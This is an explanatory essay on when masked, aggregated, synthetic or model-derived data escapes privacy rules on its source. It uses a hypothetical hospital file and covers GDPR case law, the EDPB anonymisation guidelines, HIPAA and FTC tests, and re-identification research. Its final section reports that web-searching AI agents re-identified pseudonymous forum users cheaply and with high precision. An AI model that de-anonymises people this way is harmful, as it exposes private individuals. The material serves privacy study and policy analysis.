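# When Transformed Data Escapes the Rules on Its Source

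## Sources, transformations and what a rule attaches to

Many rules on information apply to a source, such as a patient's record, a book, a machine-written text or a powerful AI model. People usually transform the source by masking, averaging or paraphrasing it, or by training software on it, and the transformed artifact may retain nearly everything in the source or almost nothing. Privacy regulators, copyright courts and AI safety agencies must then decide whether the rules on the source still apply. A single hospital file illustrates most of what makes this decision hard.

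### One file, six transformations

Suppose a European hospital keeps a file on 5,000 patients. Each row holds a name, a birth date, a postcode, diagnoses, test results and a discharge letter. All of this is personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore requires the hospital to have a legal basis for using it, to tell patients who receives it and to keep it secure. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

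The hospital first replaces names and patient numbers with codes, and keeps the list that matches codes to people. The result is pseudonymised data. It still includes birth dates, postcodes and diagnoses, and a rare disease in a small town can point to one person without any name. The hospital can look anyone up, so its duties continue, but a recipient may be in a different position. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discusses almost this case in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), open for comment until 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In the EDPB's example, a hospital sends coded excerpts to an independent research institute. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on what it could do to identify the patients.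 Even if it could do nothing, the hospital must still treat the excerpts as personal data.

Next the hospital publishes a table of the average length of stay and cost of treatment for each diagnosis, without the individual patients' rows. Such a table usually reveals nothing about any one patient, and the hospital's duties then don't extend to it. But subtraction can sometimes recover one patient's data. In an example from the EDPB, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report adds that there are six engineers and that five of them, who make up one team, earn €480,000 in total. The sixth therefore earns €70,000. A hospital would make the same mistake if it published the total cost of treating six patients with a rare disease, and later the total for five of those six.

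The remaining steps involve a machine learning model, which is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the function reproduces the patterns in a set of examples. A very small model might predict length of stay as *a* + *b* × age. Training it on the hospital's file would set *a* and *b*, and those two numbers would summarise 5,000 patients much as an average does. Large models have billions of weights, so they have room to retain details of individual records, as Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*.

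To make a synthetic copy of its file, the hospital trains a model to produce rows that resemble the real ones, then generates 5,000 new rows, none of which belongs to a real patient. The copy is meant to preserve the relations between columns, such as older patients staying longer and certain drugs going with certain diagnoses. It may also reproduce details of a very unusual patient if the training data contained only one such case. The EDPB therefore does not automatically exempt synthetic data from data protection rules. If someone can query the copy and learn something new about a particular patient that comes from that patient's own record, the copy fails one of the EDPB's tests for anonymity.

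Then the hospital trains a model to predict diagnoses and considers giving the weights to another hospital. The weights are a list of numbers in place of the patient rows, and nobody can tell what they hold by reading them. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, explain the problem with a 36-year-old patient. If the patient has weight loss and a cough, the model should suggest tuberculosis. If the patient has only hypertension and knee pain, it should not, and if it does so because this person had tuberculosis in the training data, it has revealed private medical information. The two predictions can look alike from outside. When the researchers gave one model the record of a 48-year-old with a history of falls and no sign of a drinking problem, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations it generated.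 They flagged the case for further checks, which seems right, since falls and drinking also go together in the general population. Brännvall and colleagues place trained models on a range from no more revealing than a table of averages to effectively a copy of the patient file. The hospital's duties depend on where its model lies in that range.

The hospital could instead keep the weights and let outsiders query the model, which would answer in new wording. Paraphrasing a discharge letter removes its phrasing, which may matter a good deal to copyright, but it can leave every fact in place. "Most patients with this condition go home within a week" is harmless, but a reworded sentence about one recognisable patient's HIV status is as much a disclosure as the original letter. So the hospital has to judge each answer separately. It can limit the number of questions or shut the service down, but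 it cannot take back answers it has already given.

Finally, a company collects those answers and trains a smaller model on them. This is distillation, in which the hospital's model is the teacher and the company's is the student. The motive is usually practical. In *SHIELD* (2026), researchers used a large commercial model to mark identifying details in about 13,000 clinical notes, then used those labels to train small models that can run on ordinary processors inside a hospital's protected network. Those students still learned from real notes, whereas the company's student never touches the hospital's file, so anything it contains about a patient must have come through the teacher's answers. The answers may pass on little of what the teacher memorised. In one experiment, reported in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a teacher had memorised 1,955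 training examples that an ordinarily trained comparison model had not, and the student picked up only 18 of them. It would be odd to hold the hospital answerable for a student that contains no information about any patient, although the student would not exist without the file.

### Content, origin and capability

Whether the hospital's duties apply to the student depends on what the rule attaches to. A content rule applies because of what an artifact reveals or reproduces. UK Biobank, a large British health study, has a content rule for trained models. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to share a model trained on participants' data unless the model can retrieve individual records, generate equivalent ones or otherwise substitute for access to the data.

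An origin rule applies to an artifact because of where it came from, whatever it now contains. PhysioNet, which distributes a collection of de-identified intensive-care records called MIMIC, has such a rule. Its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) ask researchers to treat every derived dataset or model as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the source's agreement. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) reminds users that they may not pass the data to third parties through online AI services.

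A capability rule applies to an artifact because of what it can do, or because of a proxy for that. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

Take a model with five weights that predicts length of stay from MIMIC records. It almost certainly reveals nobody, so a content rule would let it go. PhysioNet's origin rule still covers it. No compute threshold comes anywhere near it. The hospital's six artifacts divide up in a similar way:

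| Artifact | Content rule | Origin rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded file | Applies to the hospital; may not apply to a recipient | Applies | Does not apply |
| Table of averages | Lapses, unless subtraction exposes someone | Applies | Does not apply |
| Synthetic copy | Depends on whether real patients show through | Applies | Does not apply |
| Trained model | Depends on how much detail the weights hold | Applies | Applies if the model is powerful enough |
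| Paraphrased answers | Depends on each answer | Applies | Applies to the model, not to its answers |
| Distilled student | Lapses if no patient's details came through | Applies if the rule reaches derivatives of derivatives | Depends on the student's abilities, or on its own training compute |

Real policies are less tidy than the table. UK Biobank's condition bars models that generate participant-level data even when the data is synthetic, so a generator that exposes no real participant could still breach it. UK LLC, a secure research environment for British population studies, never lets a trained model out, whatever its type or intended use. This is an origin rule in form, but the stated reason for it is the risk that weights contain participants' details, which is a concern about content. Custodians may well prefer to regulate by origin when they have no reliable way to inspect content.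 UK LLC's policy also shows some concern about capability, warning that modern models can predict outcomes well beyond the project a researcher has permission for.

### Reversal, retained information and descent

Arguments about transformed data often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether anyone can reconstruct the source from the transformed data, whether that data still carries the source's information, and whether it was derived from the source.

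Encryption is the clearest example of a reversible change. Anyone with the key can recover every row of an encrypted patient file, so the EDPB distinguishes encryption from anonymisation. The hospital's coded file is reversible for as long as the hospital keeps its list. Destroying the list would make the change irreversible, but it would not protect a patient whose neighbour knows her birthday and postcode, because the neighbour could still read the rest of her row. Likewise, nobody could rebuild the company's payroll from the two totals in the salary example, but those totals reveal one engineer's pay to the exact euro.

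The EDPB describes a comparison that tests for retained information. Let *D* be the hospital's file, *D′* the same file without one patient's records, and *A* the transformation. The hospital produces both *A(D)* and *A(D′)* and checks what someone could infer about that patient from each. If an inference works equally well from both, it rests on patterns in the population. For example, a model will link coughing and weight loss to tuberculosis whether or not this patient was in the file. If the inference works only from *A(D)*, it depends on the patient's own record. The check covers one patient at a time, while the legal standard protects every patient. Brännvall and colleagues also note that nobody can repeat the check once the hospital has deleted the original data.

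Inspecting data does not reveal what it was derived from. *What Colour are your bits?* (2004) illustrates this with John Cage's silent composition *4′33″*. A friend of the essayist had recorded the piece, and insisted that a computer-generated file of zeroes of the same length would not count as a performance. The essay calls this difference "Colour", which nobody can see by looking at the bits. Similarly, an inspector who had only the weights of the company's student model might find no trace of the hospital, so an origin rule needs records of who made what from what. PhysioNet relies on depositors to declare the "parent project" of whatever they submit, which works for people who want to comply.

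The same information can also appear in a record that was not derived from the source. If the neighbour writes the patient's diagnosis in a diary, the entry has the same content as a line in the hospital's file but does not come from it.

In a dispute in England over a model called Foresight, the parties were asking different questions. Foresight predicts people's future health and was trained on de-identified records from 57 million people. NHS England paused its development in 2025 after family doctors objected, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported. The model and the data remained under NHS control in a secure environment, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025). But the RCGP, the doctors' professional body, was concerned that records intended for Covid research had been used to train an AI, beyond what patients had given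 permission for. That objection is about descent and purpose, so no test of the weights could answer it. The campaign group medConfidential raises an objection about content as well in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). It holds that very large models embed patient data in a way no one can check, and that researchers should take their findings out of the secure environment and leave the model inside. Better testing might answer the objection about content.

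### Two errors and who pays for them

A decision-maker can release an artifact that still does harm, or keep restricting one that does none. The EDPB calls wrongly declaring data anonymous a false positive, and treating anonymous data as personal a false negative. Its guidelines let organisations deliberately accept more false negatives by ignoring differences in what recipients could find out.

A bad release mainly harms the people in the data. In April 2026 UK Biobank learned that sellers on a Chinese consumer marketplace were offering its participants' records, without names. UK Biobank (2026) believes that people had altered the tables and exported them from its research platform in breach of contract, in at least two cases through a registered researcher's account. It also believes that nobody bought the data. Even so, it had to write to every participant, apologise, and let them decide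 whether to stay in the study. Its oversight committee found a lack of hard evidence on how likely re-identification was, so nobody could tell participants how large their risk was.

UK Biobank responded by closing the platform until it could check what researchers take out, so scientists who had broken no rule lost access along with those who had. The committee acknowledged that restricting access reduces both the risk and the usefulness of the data.

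Protecting patients' privacy can make a model less accurate even when research continues. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, used one set of hospital discharge summaries to train models that assign diagnostic codes, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model without formal privacy protection scored 0.52. With noise added during training to hide individual patients, and at the loosest of three privacy settings, a distilled student model scored 0.33, a directly trained model 0.30 and a model trained on synthetic notes 0.22. The score of an attack that tries to guess which patients' notes were in the training data fell from 0.57 to about 0.5, the level of random guessing. On those averages, the hospital loses a lot of accuracy for a small reduction in privacy risk. But an average can hide a few badly exposed patients, and they may not be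 the patients who suffer from a wrong code.

The person deciding often suffers little from either kind of harm. Data custodians can expect blame for a leak but hardly any for a treatment that nobody discovered, so they are likely to restrict too much. A company with a model to sell has the opposite incentive. There is a real argument for caution before release, because a custodian can lift a ban next year but nobody can recall published weights. Delay can still harm patients who would have benefited from a harmless model in the meantime.

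## Legal tests for when data stops being personal

Under the GDPR, the hospital can stop treating a transformed file as personal data if the information does not relate to a person, or if nobody can identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Judges and regulators have argued for a decade about whose ability to identify the person counts, because a hospital, a research institute and a neighbour can learn very different things from the same file.

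### What the two questions mean

A patient record relates to the patient it describes. The EDPB also treats information as relating to someone because of why it is used or how its use affects them. A car's service record relates to the mechanic if the garage could use it to measure his productivity. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes relates to the drivers, because it shows when they take breaks.

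The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat that person differently. In its example, CCTV footage shows a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

The main text on identification is Recital 26, a paragraph in the GDPR's preamble. Under it, organisations should consider every means of identifying someone that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

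Lawyers have read "another person" in two ways. On the absolute reading, it covers anyone in the world, so the hospital's coded file is personal data for everybody as long as the hospital keeps the list of names. On the relative reading, data is personal only for an organisation that could realistically identify someone, alone or with help it could actually get.

The EU's Court of Justice came close to the relative reading in *Breyer* (2016), a case under the GDPR's similarly worded predecessor. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The addresses changed with each connection, so the government could not identify visitors from them, but the visitors' internet providers could. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it could legally obtain the providers' identifying information. German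 law appeared to allow this in some cases, such as after a cyberattack. The Court excluded illegal means of identification and those that would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

### Banco Popular's shareholders

Nine years later the Court considered coded data in *EDPS v SRB*. The case began with the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It reached a preliminary decision and invited them to comment. It then sent some of the comments, with codes in place of names, to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the SRB's intervention on those people.

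The SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive anything. Several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that finding in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

In *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU summarised its judgment of 4 September 2025, which overruled the General Court on whether the comments related to their authors. The General Court had wanted the EDPS to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects. The Court of Justice thought this unnecessary, because a personal opinion expresses its author's thinking and so necessarily relates to that author.

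The Court of Justice agreed with the lower court that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every person. Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation may effectively prevent people other than the controller from identifying the people in the data.

The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. That duty is part of the relationship between the SRB and the commenters, and it applies when the SRB collects their data. The SRB knew who they were at that point, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. This makes sense because a shareholder deciding what to write may care who will read it, and coding her comment afterwards doesn't help her decide. Likewise, if the hospital plans to send coded records to an institute, it has to tell its patients, even if the institute will never learn their names.

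The Court held that the relevant perspective depends on the circumstances, and it used the sender's perspective for the duty to inform. Some coverage has oversimplified the ruling. For example, PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that the Court requires an assessment from the recipient's perspective. The judgment did not end the litigation, because the Court sent the dispute back to the General Court (Court of Justice of the EU, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

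### Whose abilities count

The EDPB based its draft guidelines of 7 July 2026 largely on this ruling. The guidelines update a 2014 opinion, but organisations that assessed their data under that opinion needn't do so again. The EDPB had not published a final version by early December, so details may change.

An organisation first asks for whom it wants the data to be anonymous. If it gives the data to an independent recipient, it has to consider that recipient's ability to identify people. If it publishes the data, it has to consider the abilities of a much wider group. The EDPB cites *OC v Commission*, where the Court of Justice considered whether an EU press release contained personal data. Press releases are for journalists, some of whom are skilled investigators, so the Court took their abilities into account.

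A different rule covers processors, which are companies that handle data on a controller's behalf. Whether the data is personal for either of them depends on whether the controller can identify the people in it. Otherwise the hospital could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing its statistics to a company that never sees the list of names.

An organisation's means of identifying people also include help from others. If a business partner couldn't re-identify anyone itself but could easily hire a firm that can, the EDPB counts the firm's technique among the partner's means. If an institute cannot identify anyone but is reasonably likely to pass its table to a company that may be able to, the table is personal data for the company, for the transfer and, indirectly, for the institute.

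Those who might identify a patient can include rogue employees, neighbours, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals, though an organisation needn't consider all of them in every case. The EDPB warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify patients. Motives change, and people also identify someone by accident or because circumstances force them to.

A legal ban on re-identification can affect whether data counts as personal, since most people obey the law. But the EDPB lets evidence rebut that assumption, for example if nobody enforces the ban or people have broken it in similar situations. In one of its examples, a media company shares data that could be re-identified only with its own confidential files. The law forbids outsiders to enter its servers, but its security is out of date and hackers have broken in before, some of them beyond the reach of EU law. The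 company decides to fix its security before testing the data again.

A contract carries less weight than a law because the parties can rewrite or ignore it. The EDPB therefore accepts contractual terms only as a supplement to technical protection, and wants them to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. UK Biobank's experience supports this caution. Its researchers had signed contracts, but participants' records still ended up on a marketplace.

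The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, requires Google's parent company Alphabet to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. In a letter of 5 May 2026, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), commented on the European Commission's proposed safeguards for this data. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reported the objection that the board had accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data that it called highly unique. Talus had tried to limit the precedent by writing that the safeguards belonged to a specific legal setting, in which the Commission can impose measures on Alphabet, and might not achieve anonymisation elsewhere. Companies negotiating ordinary data deals will probably cite the case anyway, because their contracts can also include a promise not to identify users.

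### Unique rows and matching records

The EDPB offers two ways to do the assessment. Under the contextual approach, the hospital examines what each relevant person or organisation could do. Under the simplified approach, the hospital ignores the differences between them and asks whether re-identification is possible at all, which is close to the absolute reading of Recital 26. The simplified approach is a voluntary safety margin, not a second legal standard, and a complainant can't use it to prove that data is personal. The hospital could start with the simplified approach and, if it finds a possible attack, switch to the contextual one to check whether anyone who might get the file could carry it out.

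Both approaches use three criteria. No Record Isolation requires that no combination of values in the data belongs to only one individual. No Linkage, as the law firm William Fry summarizes it, requires that nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to one about the same individual in another dataset. No Inference covers conclusions about a person that depend on that person's own record.

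PPC Land describes the EDPB's examples of the first two tests. In the first, a table lists the sex, date of birth, postcode and autoimmune disease of five patients. Each patient's combination is unique, so the table fails No Record Isolation. In the second, a board game shop removes names from its purchase records, but customers list the games they own on a public website. If the shop finds matching records there, its data fails No Linkage.

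If data passes all three criteria, the organisation can treat it as anonymous. If it fails one, the organisation has to look further, because a unique row may still not identify anyone. PPC Land gives the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing in the survey leads to a person, so it can still count as anonymous. By contrast, *Anonymisation* (2026), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, describes a personnel file without names in which only one row belongs to a part-time director in the legal department within a particular salary band, so the director's colleagues would know at once who that was.

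The same reasoning applies to linking tables. Matching the hospital's table to a second table without names adds information but doesn't necessarily identify anyone. The EDPB would have the hospital combine the two and test the result again. If the second table contains names, or enough detail to identify patients, the hospital's table is personal data.

Data correctly assessed as anonymous becomes personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and the controller is then answerable for what it does with the data. For example, a pharmacy chain might leak customer records next year that someone could match to a table that was anonymous this year. The EDPB also expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of finding and combining such sources. It therefore recommends periodic checks and a margin of safety.

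### One table in four places

Suppose the hospital's coded table contains each patient's sex, birth date, postcode, admission date and diagnoses. If 8,000 people live in a postcode area and their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,400 possible combinations of sex and birth date. By a rough estimate, 87% of the residents would have a combination that nobody else in the area has. If the hospital gave only the birth year, there would be 160 combinations, with about 50 residents in each.

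Either version of the table is personal data for the hospital, because the hospital has the list of names. Destroying the list would not change this while the hospital keeps the original medical records, because it could match the table's admission dates and diagnoses against them.

A cloud company that analyses the table on the hospital's instructions is a processor. The table is personal data for the company too, even if its staff couldn't name any of the patients. The company must keep the table secure and follow the GDPR's other rules for processors.

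Whether the table is personal data for an independent institute depends on the institute's own ability to identify people in it. If the table has full birth dates and postcodes, the institute could probably match some rows to other records or pay someone to do so, and the table would be personal data. If it has only birth years and larger areas, it might not be. The EDPB describes a similar case in which a research institute has deleted the original data and holds a table with sex, birth year and a shortened postcode. To learn a patient's diagnosis from it, someone would need to know those details and that the patient was in the table. The institute considers its own staff, hackers, public authorities and people who receive the file by mistake, and concludes that none of them would know who was in it.

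Patients' friends and relatives might know enough to identify them. The institute leaves this group out because it thinks a leak is unlikely, and a leak that reaches them extremely unlikely. This seems the weakest step in the argument, because a hacker can post a file online, where a curious relative can search it. The EDPB does say that the conclusion depends on the particular circumstances and needs careful reasoning. An institute that relies on it should be able to justify it with more than password security.

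If the hospital publishes the table, the test must consider what anyone might know, including a neighbour's memory of an ambulance in March. The version with full birth dates is clearly personal data. The reduced version could still expose a patient with an unusual combination of diagnoses. The EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for every patient in an anonymous dataset, so one exposed patient among 5,000 means the table isn't anonymous. If the hospital can't separate that patient's row from the others, it has to treat the whole table as personal data.

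### The dispute over the definition

The European Commission had supported the SRB in court, while the EDPB had supported the EDPS. They soon disagreed about what the judgment meant. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One change would write the relative test into Article 4(1), the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to PPC Land, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person. Under a further clause, it would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient had such means.

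The Commission presented the change as taking account of the SRB judgment, according to IAPP (2026), the news service of a privacy professionals' association. The change is attractive for its legal certainty, since an institute with coded records could read in the statute that it is outside the GDPR instead of having to infer this from case law, as it does today. The German government had complained in October 2025 that organisations did not know what anonymisation and pseudonymisation had to achieve.

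The regulators answered in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. In the press release, the heads of the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, and the EDPS head warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Their most specific objection, as PPC Land reports it, is that the clause on later recipients contradicts SRB itself, because the Court accepted that otherwise anonymous data can become personal when an organisation makes it available to someone able to identify people.

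The difference would matter if the institute wanted to sell its table to an insurer whose own files list the same admission dates and diagnoses next to names. On the EDPB's reading, the likely sale makes the table personal data for the institute, which then needs a legal basis for selling it. Under the Commission's text, the insurer's ability to identify patients would not by itself bring the institute under the GDPR. The insurer would have to comply with the GDPR once it had the table, but the institute might not need a legal basis for selling it.

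The Commission's clause has some merit, since an institute can't know what information every future recipient will hold. But a seller normally knows who its buyer is, and the regulators seem to have the better reading of the case law on this point. The rest of the Commission's proposal would change less than the dispute suggests, because the Court has already accepted that the same coded data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

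National governments sided with the regulators. IAPP reported that the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, circulated a draft on 20 February 2026 that removed the new definition. According to Digital Watch's *EU drops revised GDPR personal data definition amid regulatory pressure*, attention shifted to guidelines on pseudonymisation that the EDPB was preparing. The Council's agreed position of 21 October keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

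Parliament still had no position when the Council announced its own, and White notes that the final negotiations cannot begin until it does. Parliament's negotiators presented a first draft report on 13 July. By October members had tabled many amendments, and the privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and electronic privacy alone (*Ranking*, 2026). Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading Parliament's work on the package, opposes changing the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). With the governments and a leading member of Parliament against it, the Commission's definition looks unlikely to survive, though an amendment could still revive part of it.

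### American and British tests

US law has several tests, depending on who holds the data. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers most hospitals and health insurers, along with their contractors, and gives them two ways to de-identify patient records. One, called Safe Harbor, requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and any date about a patient more exact than the year. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

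The other route, Expert Determination, requires someone with statistical expertise to find that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify a patient using the data and other reasonably available information. The expert documents the reasoning, but HIPAA sets no number for "very small". Expert Determination resembles the EDPB's contextual approach, while Safe Harbor is cheaper and more predictable but takes little account of the particular data.

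HIPAA lets an American hospital treat the coded table as de-identified even if it keeps the list that matches codes to patients, provided it has not derived the codes from patient information and does not disclose the list. Under the GDPR, the table is still personal data for a European hospital that keeps such a list.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, set out a three-part test in a 2012 privacy report. A company should take reasonable steps to de-identify its data, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and contractually forbid recipients from re-identifying it. A company that breaks its public commitment may have deceived consumers, which gives the FTC a basis for enforcement. California's consumer privacy law similarly requires that the data not be reasonably linkable to a particular consumer, and that the business make the public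 commitment and bind recipients by contract. California separately exempts patient data that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard, but generally bans re-identifying it.

The American tests make a contract a condition of release, even when a company has already made the data hard to link. The EDPB treats a contract as a supplement to technical measures, so a European company can't use one in their place. The approaches differ less in practice than on paper, since the FTC and California also require the data to be hard to link.

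The FTC has also rejected the claim, often made by companies, that hashing makes data anonymous. A hash function turns an email address or phone number into a string of characters that looks random, but the same input always gives the same string. Two companies that hash their customers' email addresses in the same way can compare the strings to find the customers they share. With ordinary hash functions, a modern computer can also quickly hash every possible ten-digit phone number, at most 10 billion, and look up which one produced a given string. FTC staff stated their position in the title of a July 2024 post, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*. In its 2023 case against the online counselling service BetterHelp, the FTC alleged that the company had sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook could match them to its users. The EDPB takes a similar view of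 pseudonyms that are easy to reverse or that let an advertiser follow one person across websites.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's basic test after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends checking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone in the data. The intruder is a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge who can search the internet, visit libraries, read public records and question people who might know more. By default the intruder has no hacking skills and doesn't commit burglary, whereas the EDPB's list includes cybercriminals and intelligence agencies. An organisation has to consider separately whether someone with private knowledge, such as a neighbour, could identify a person in the data.

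Applying each test to the same table shows these differences, leaving aside which organisations each law covers. Suppose the hospital wants to put a reduced table online for anyone to download. It contains a random code, sex, birth year, the first three digits of the postcode, admission year and all diagnoses. One patient has an extremely rare disease and once talked about it in a local newspaper. Her row also lists depression, which she has never mentioned publicly.

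| Test | Likely result for the published table |
|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Personal data, because readers of the newspaper could find her row |
| HIPAA: Safe Harbor | De-identified, unless the hospital actually knows that the row could identify her |
| HIPAA: Expert Determination | Not de-identified until the hospital removes or generalises the rare diagnosis |
| FTC and California | Not de-identified, because her row is linkable and the hospital has no contract with people who download it |
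| UK: motivated intruder | Personal data, because a newspaper search would lead to her |

Safe Harbor differs from the other tests because diagnoses are not among its 18 identifiers. Removing the rare disease from the table would probably satisfy the expert determination and motivated intruder tests, if nothing else in the row stood out. The FTC and California tests would still require a contract with everyone who received the table.

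Safe Harbor can also be stricter than the other tests. For example, a hospital that performs hundreds of flu tests a day might release a list of 5,000 of them, giving only the date and result of each. A motivated intruder probably couldn't identify anyone from the list, and an expert would probably approve its release. It would still fail Safe Harbor, because the exact date of a patient's test is one of the 18 identifiers.

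## Evidence on tracing masked data back to people

Most legal tests for anonymity depend on how likely it is that someone could work out whom a record describes. Researchers have tried to measure this by trying to identify people in masked data. For decades, each attempt required a specialist and a program written for that dataset. In 2026, several teams gave the work to AI agents, which are language models that can search the web or run software without step-by-step instructions. One team's attempts cost between one and four dollars each.

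### From a unique row to a name

A row can be unique in its dataset without identifying anyone, as in the EDPB's cinema survey. To re-identify the person, an attacker has to link the row correctly to a record elsewhere, usually one with a name.

Suppose only one woman in the hospital's file was born on 12 March 1951 and lives in a certain postcode area. A neighbour finds one woman with that birth date and postcode on a voter list and concludes that she is the patient. The neighbour may be wrong, because another woman born that day might live there without being on the list, a clerk might have mistyped the date, or the patient might have moved since the list was made. For reasons like these, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) argue in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* that an attack counts as a success only once the attacker has verified the match.

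*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) starts from classic results, several of which are about uniqueness. Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex single out 87% of the US population. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users. Neither percentage measures how many people were named. To name a phone user, an attacker would first have to know four places where that person had been, and when.

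In the 1990s, a Massachusetts insurance commission released claims data on 135,000 patients without their names. Sweeney used the Cambridge voter list, which cost $20 and shared three fields with the claims data, to identify the hospital record of the state's governor.

The Netflix case also shows the difference between singling out a record and linking it to a person. For a programming contest, Netflix published the film ratings of about half a million subscribers with their names removed. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that eight ratings with approximate dates would single out 99% of the subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong. When they compared the data with a small sample of public reviews on the film site IMDb, they found strong matches for two people.

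A published file usually covers only part of the population, so a row that is unique in the file may also match someone outside it. In 2019, Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and de Montjoye tested how much protection this gives, using a statistical model that estimates how often such matches exist. They concluded that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Partial coverage therefore gives little protection against an attacker who already has 15 accurate attributes and a name to go with them, though real attackers may not have that much information.

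### Data masked to a recognised standard

El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 to find out how often attacks had succeeded. They screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 in which someone had re-identified individuals. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, and 34% in the attacks on health data. Both averages are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 5% to 48% and 0% to 74%.

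In 12 of the 14 cases, the data had not been masked to a recognised standard, for which the reviewers used the two HIPAA routes. Only one attack on health data targeted a file that met the standard, and it re-identified 0.013% of the records. So the 26% mostly reflects poor masking. But one health dataset can't show that good masking works, and the reviewers called the evidence insufficient for a conclusion about de-identification methods.

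Published attacks are also a biased sample. Researchers are less likely to attempt an attack that looks hopeless or to publish one that failed, and criminals don't publish their successes. The review repeats an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find his customers in a cancer registry. The reviewers also had a stake in the subject. A *Correction* (2015) disclosed that all four consulted on de-identification and that El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics.

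Narayanan and Edward Felten gave the best-known reply to defenders of de-identification in *No Silver Bullet* (2014). They argued that attempts to measure how well de-identification works assume an attacker with artificially limited information, and so create a false sense of security. This seems right for data that anyone can download, since the custodian doesn't know what other information a downloader has, but it is less persuasive for data that stays in a secure environment. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) found no research describing a way to re-identify people when the custodian prevents linking to other data and strictly limits access. It also noted that none of the attacks on health data in the 2011 review involved clinical text, such as discharge letters.

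### Agents that read and compare

The older methods needed columns to compare, such as ratings or birth dates, but a language model can work from ordinary writing. It might extract a town from one of someone's posts, a former employer from another and an unusual hobby from a third, then look for a person who fits all three.

An attacker can decline to guess when unsure, so researchers report both recall and precision. Recall is the share of people the attacker identifies correctly, counting only those who have a match to find. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct. Demanding stronger evidence before guessing usually raises precision and lowers recall.

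Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. The researchers removed names, usernames, web addresses and other direct identifiers, but kept details such as employers and interests. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly (67% recall at 90% precision), and made no guess about nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

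Results varied a lot with what people had written. In two smaller tests on Reddit, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics, at 72% precision. It identified only 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers in software, at 90% precision. Many of those 36 wrote about general software topics and hardly mentioned their employers or projects.

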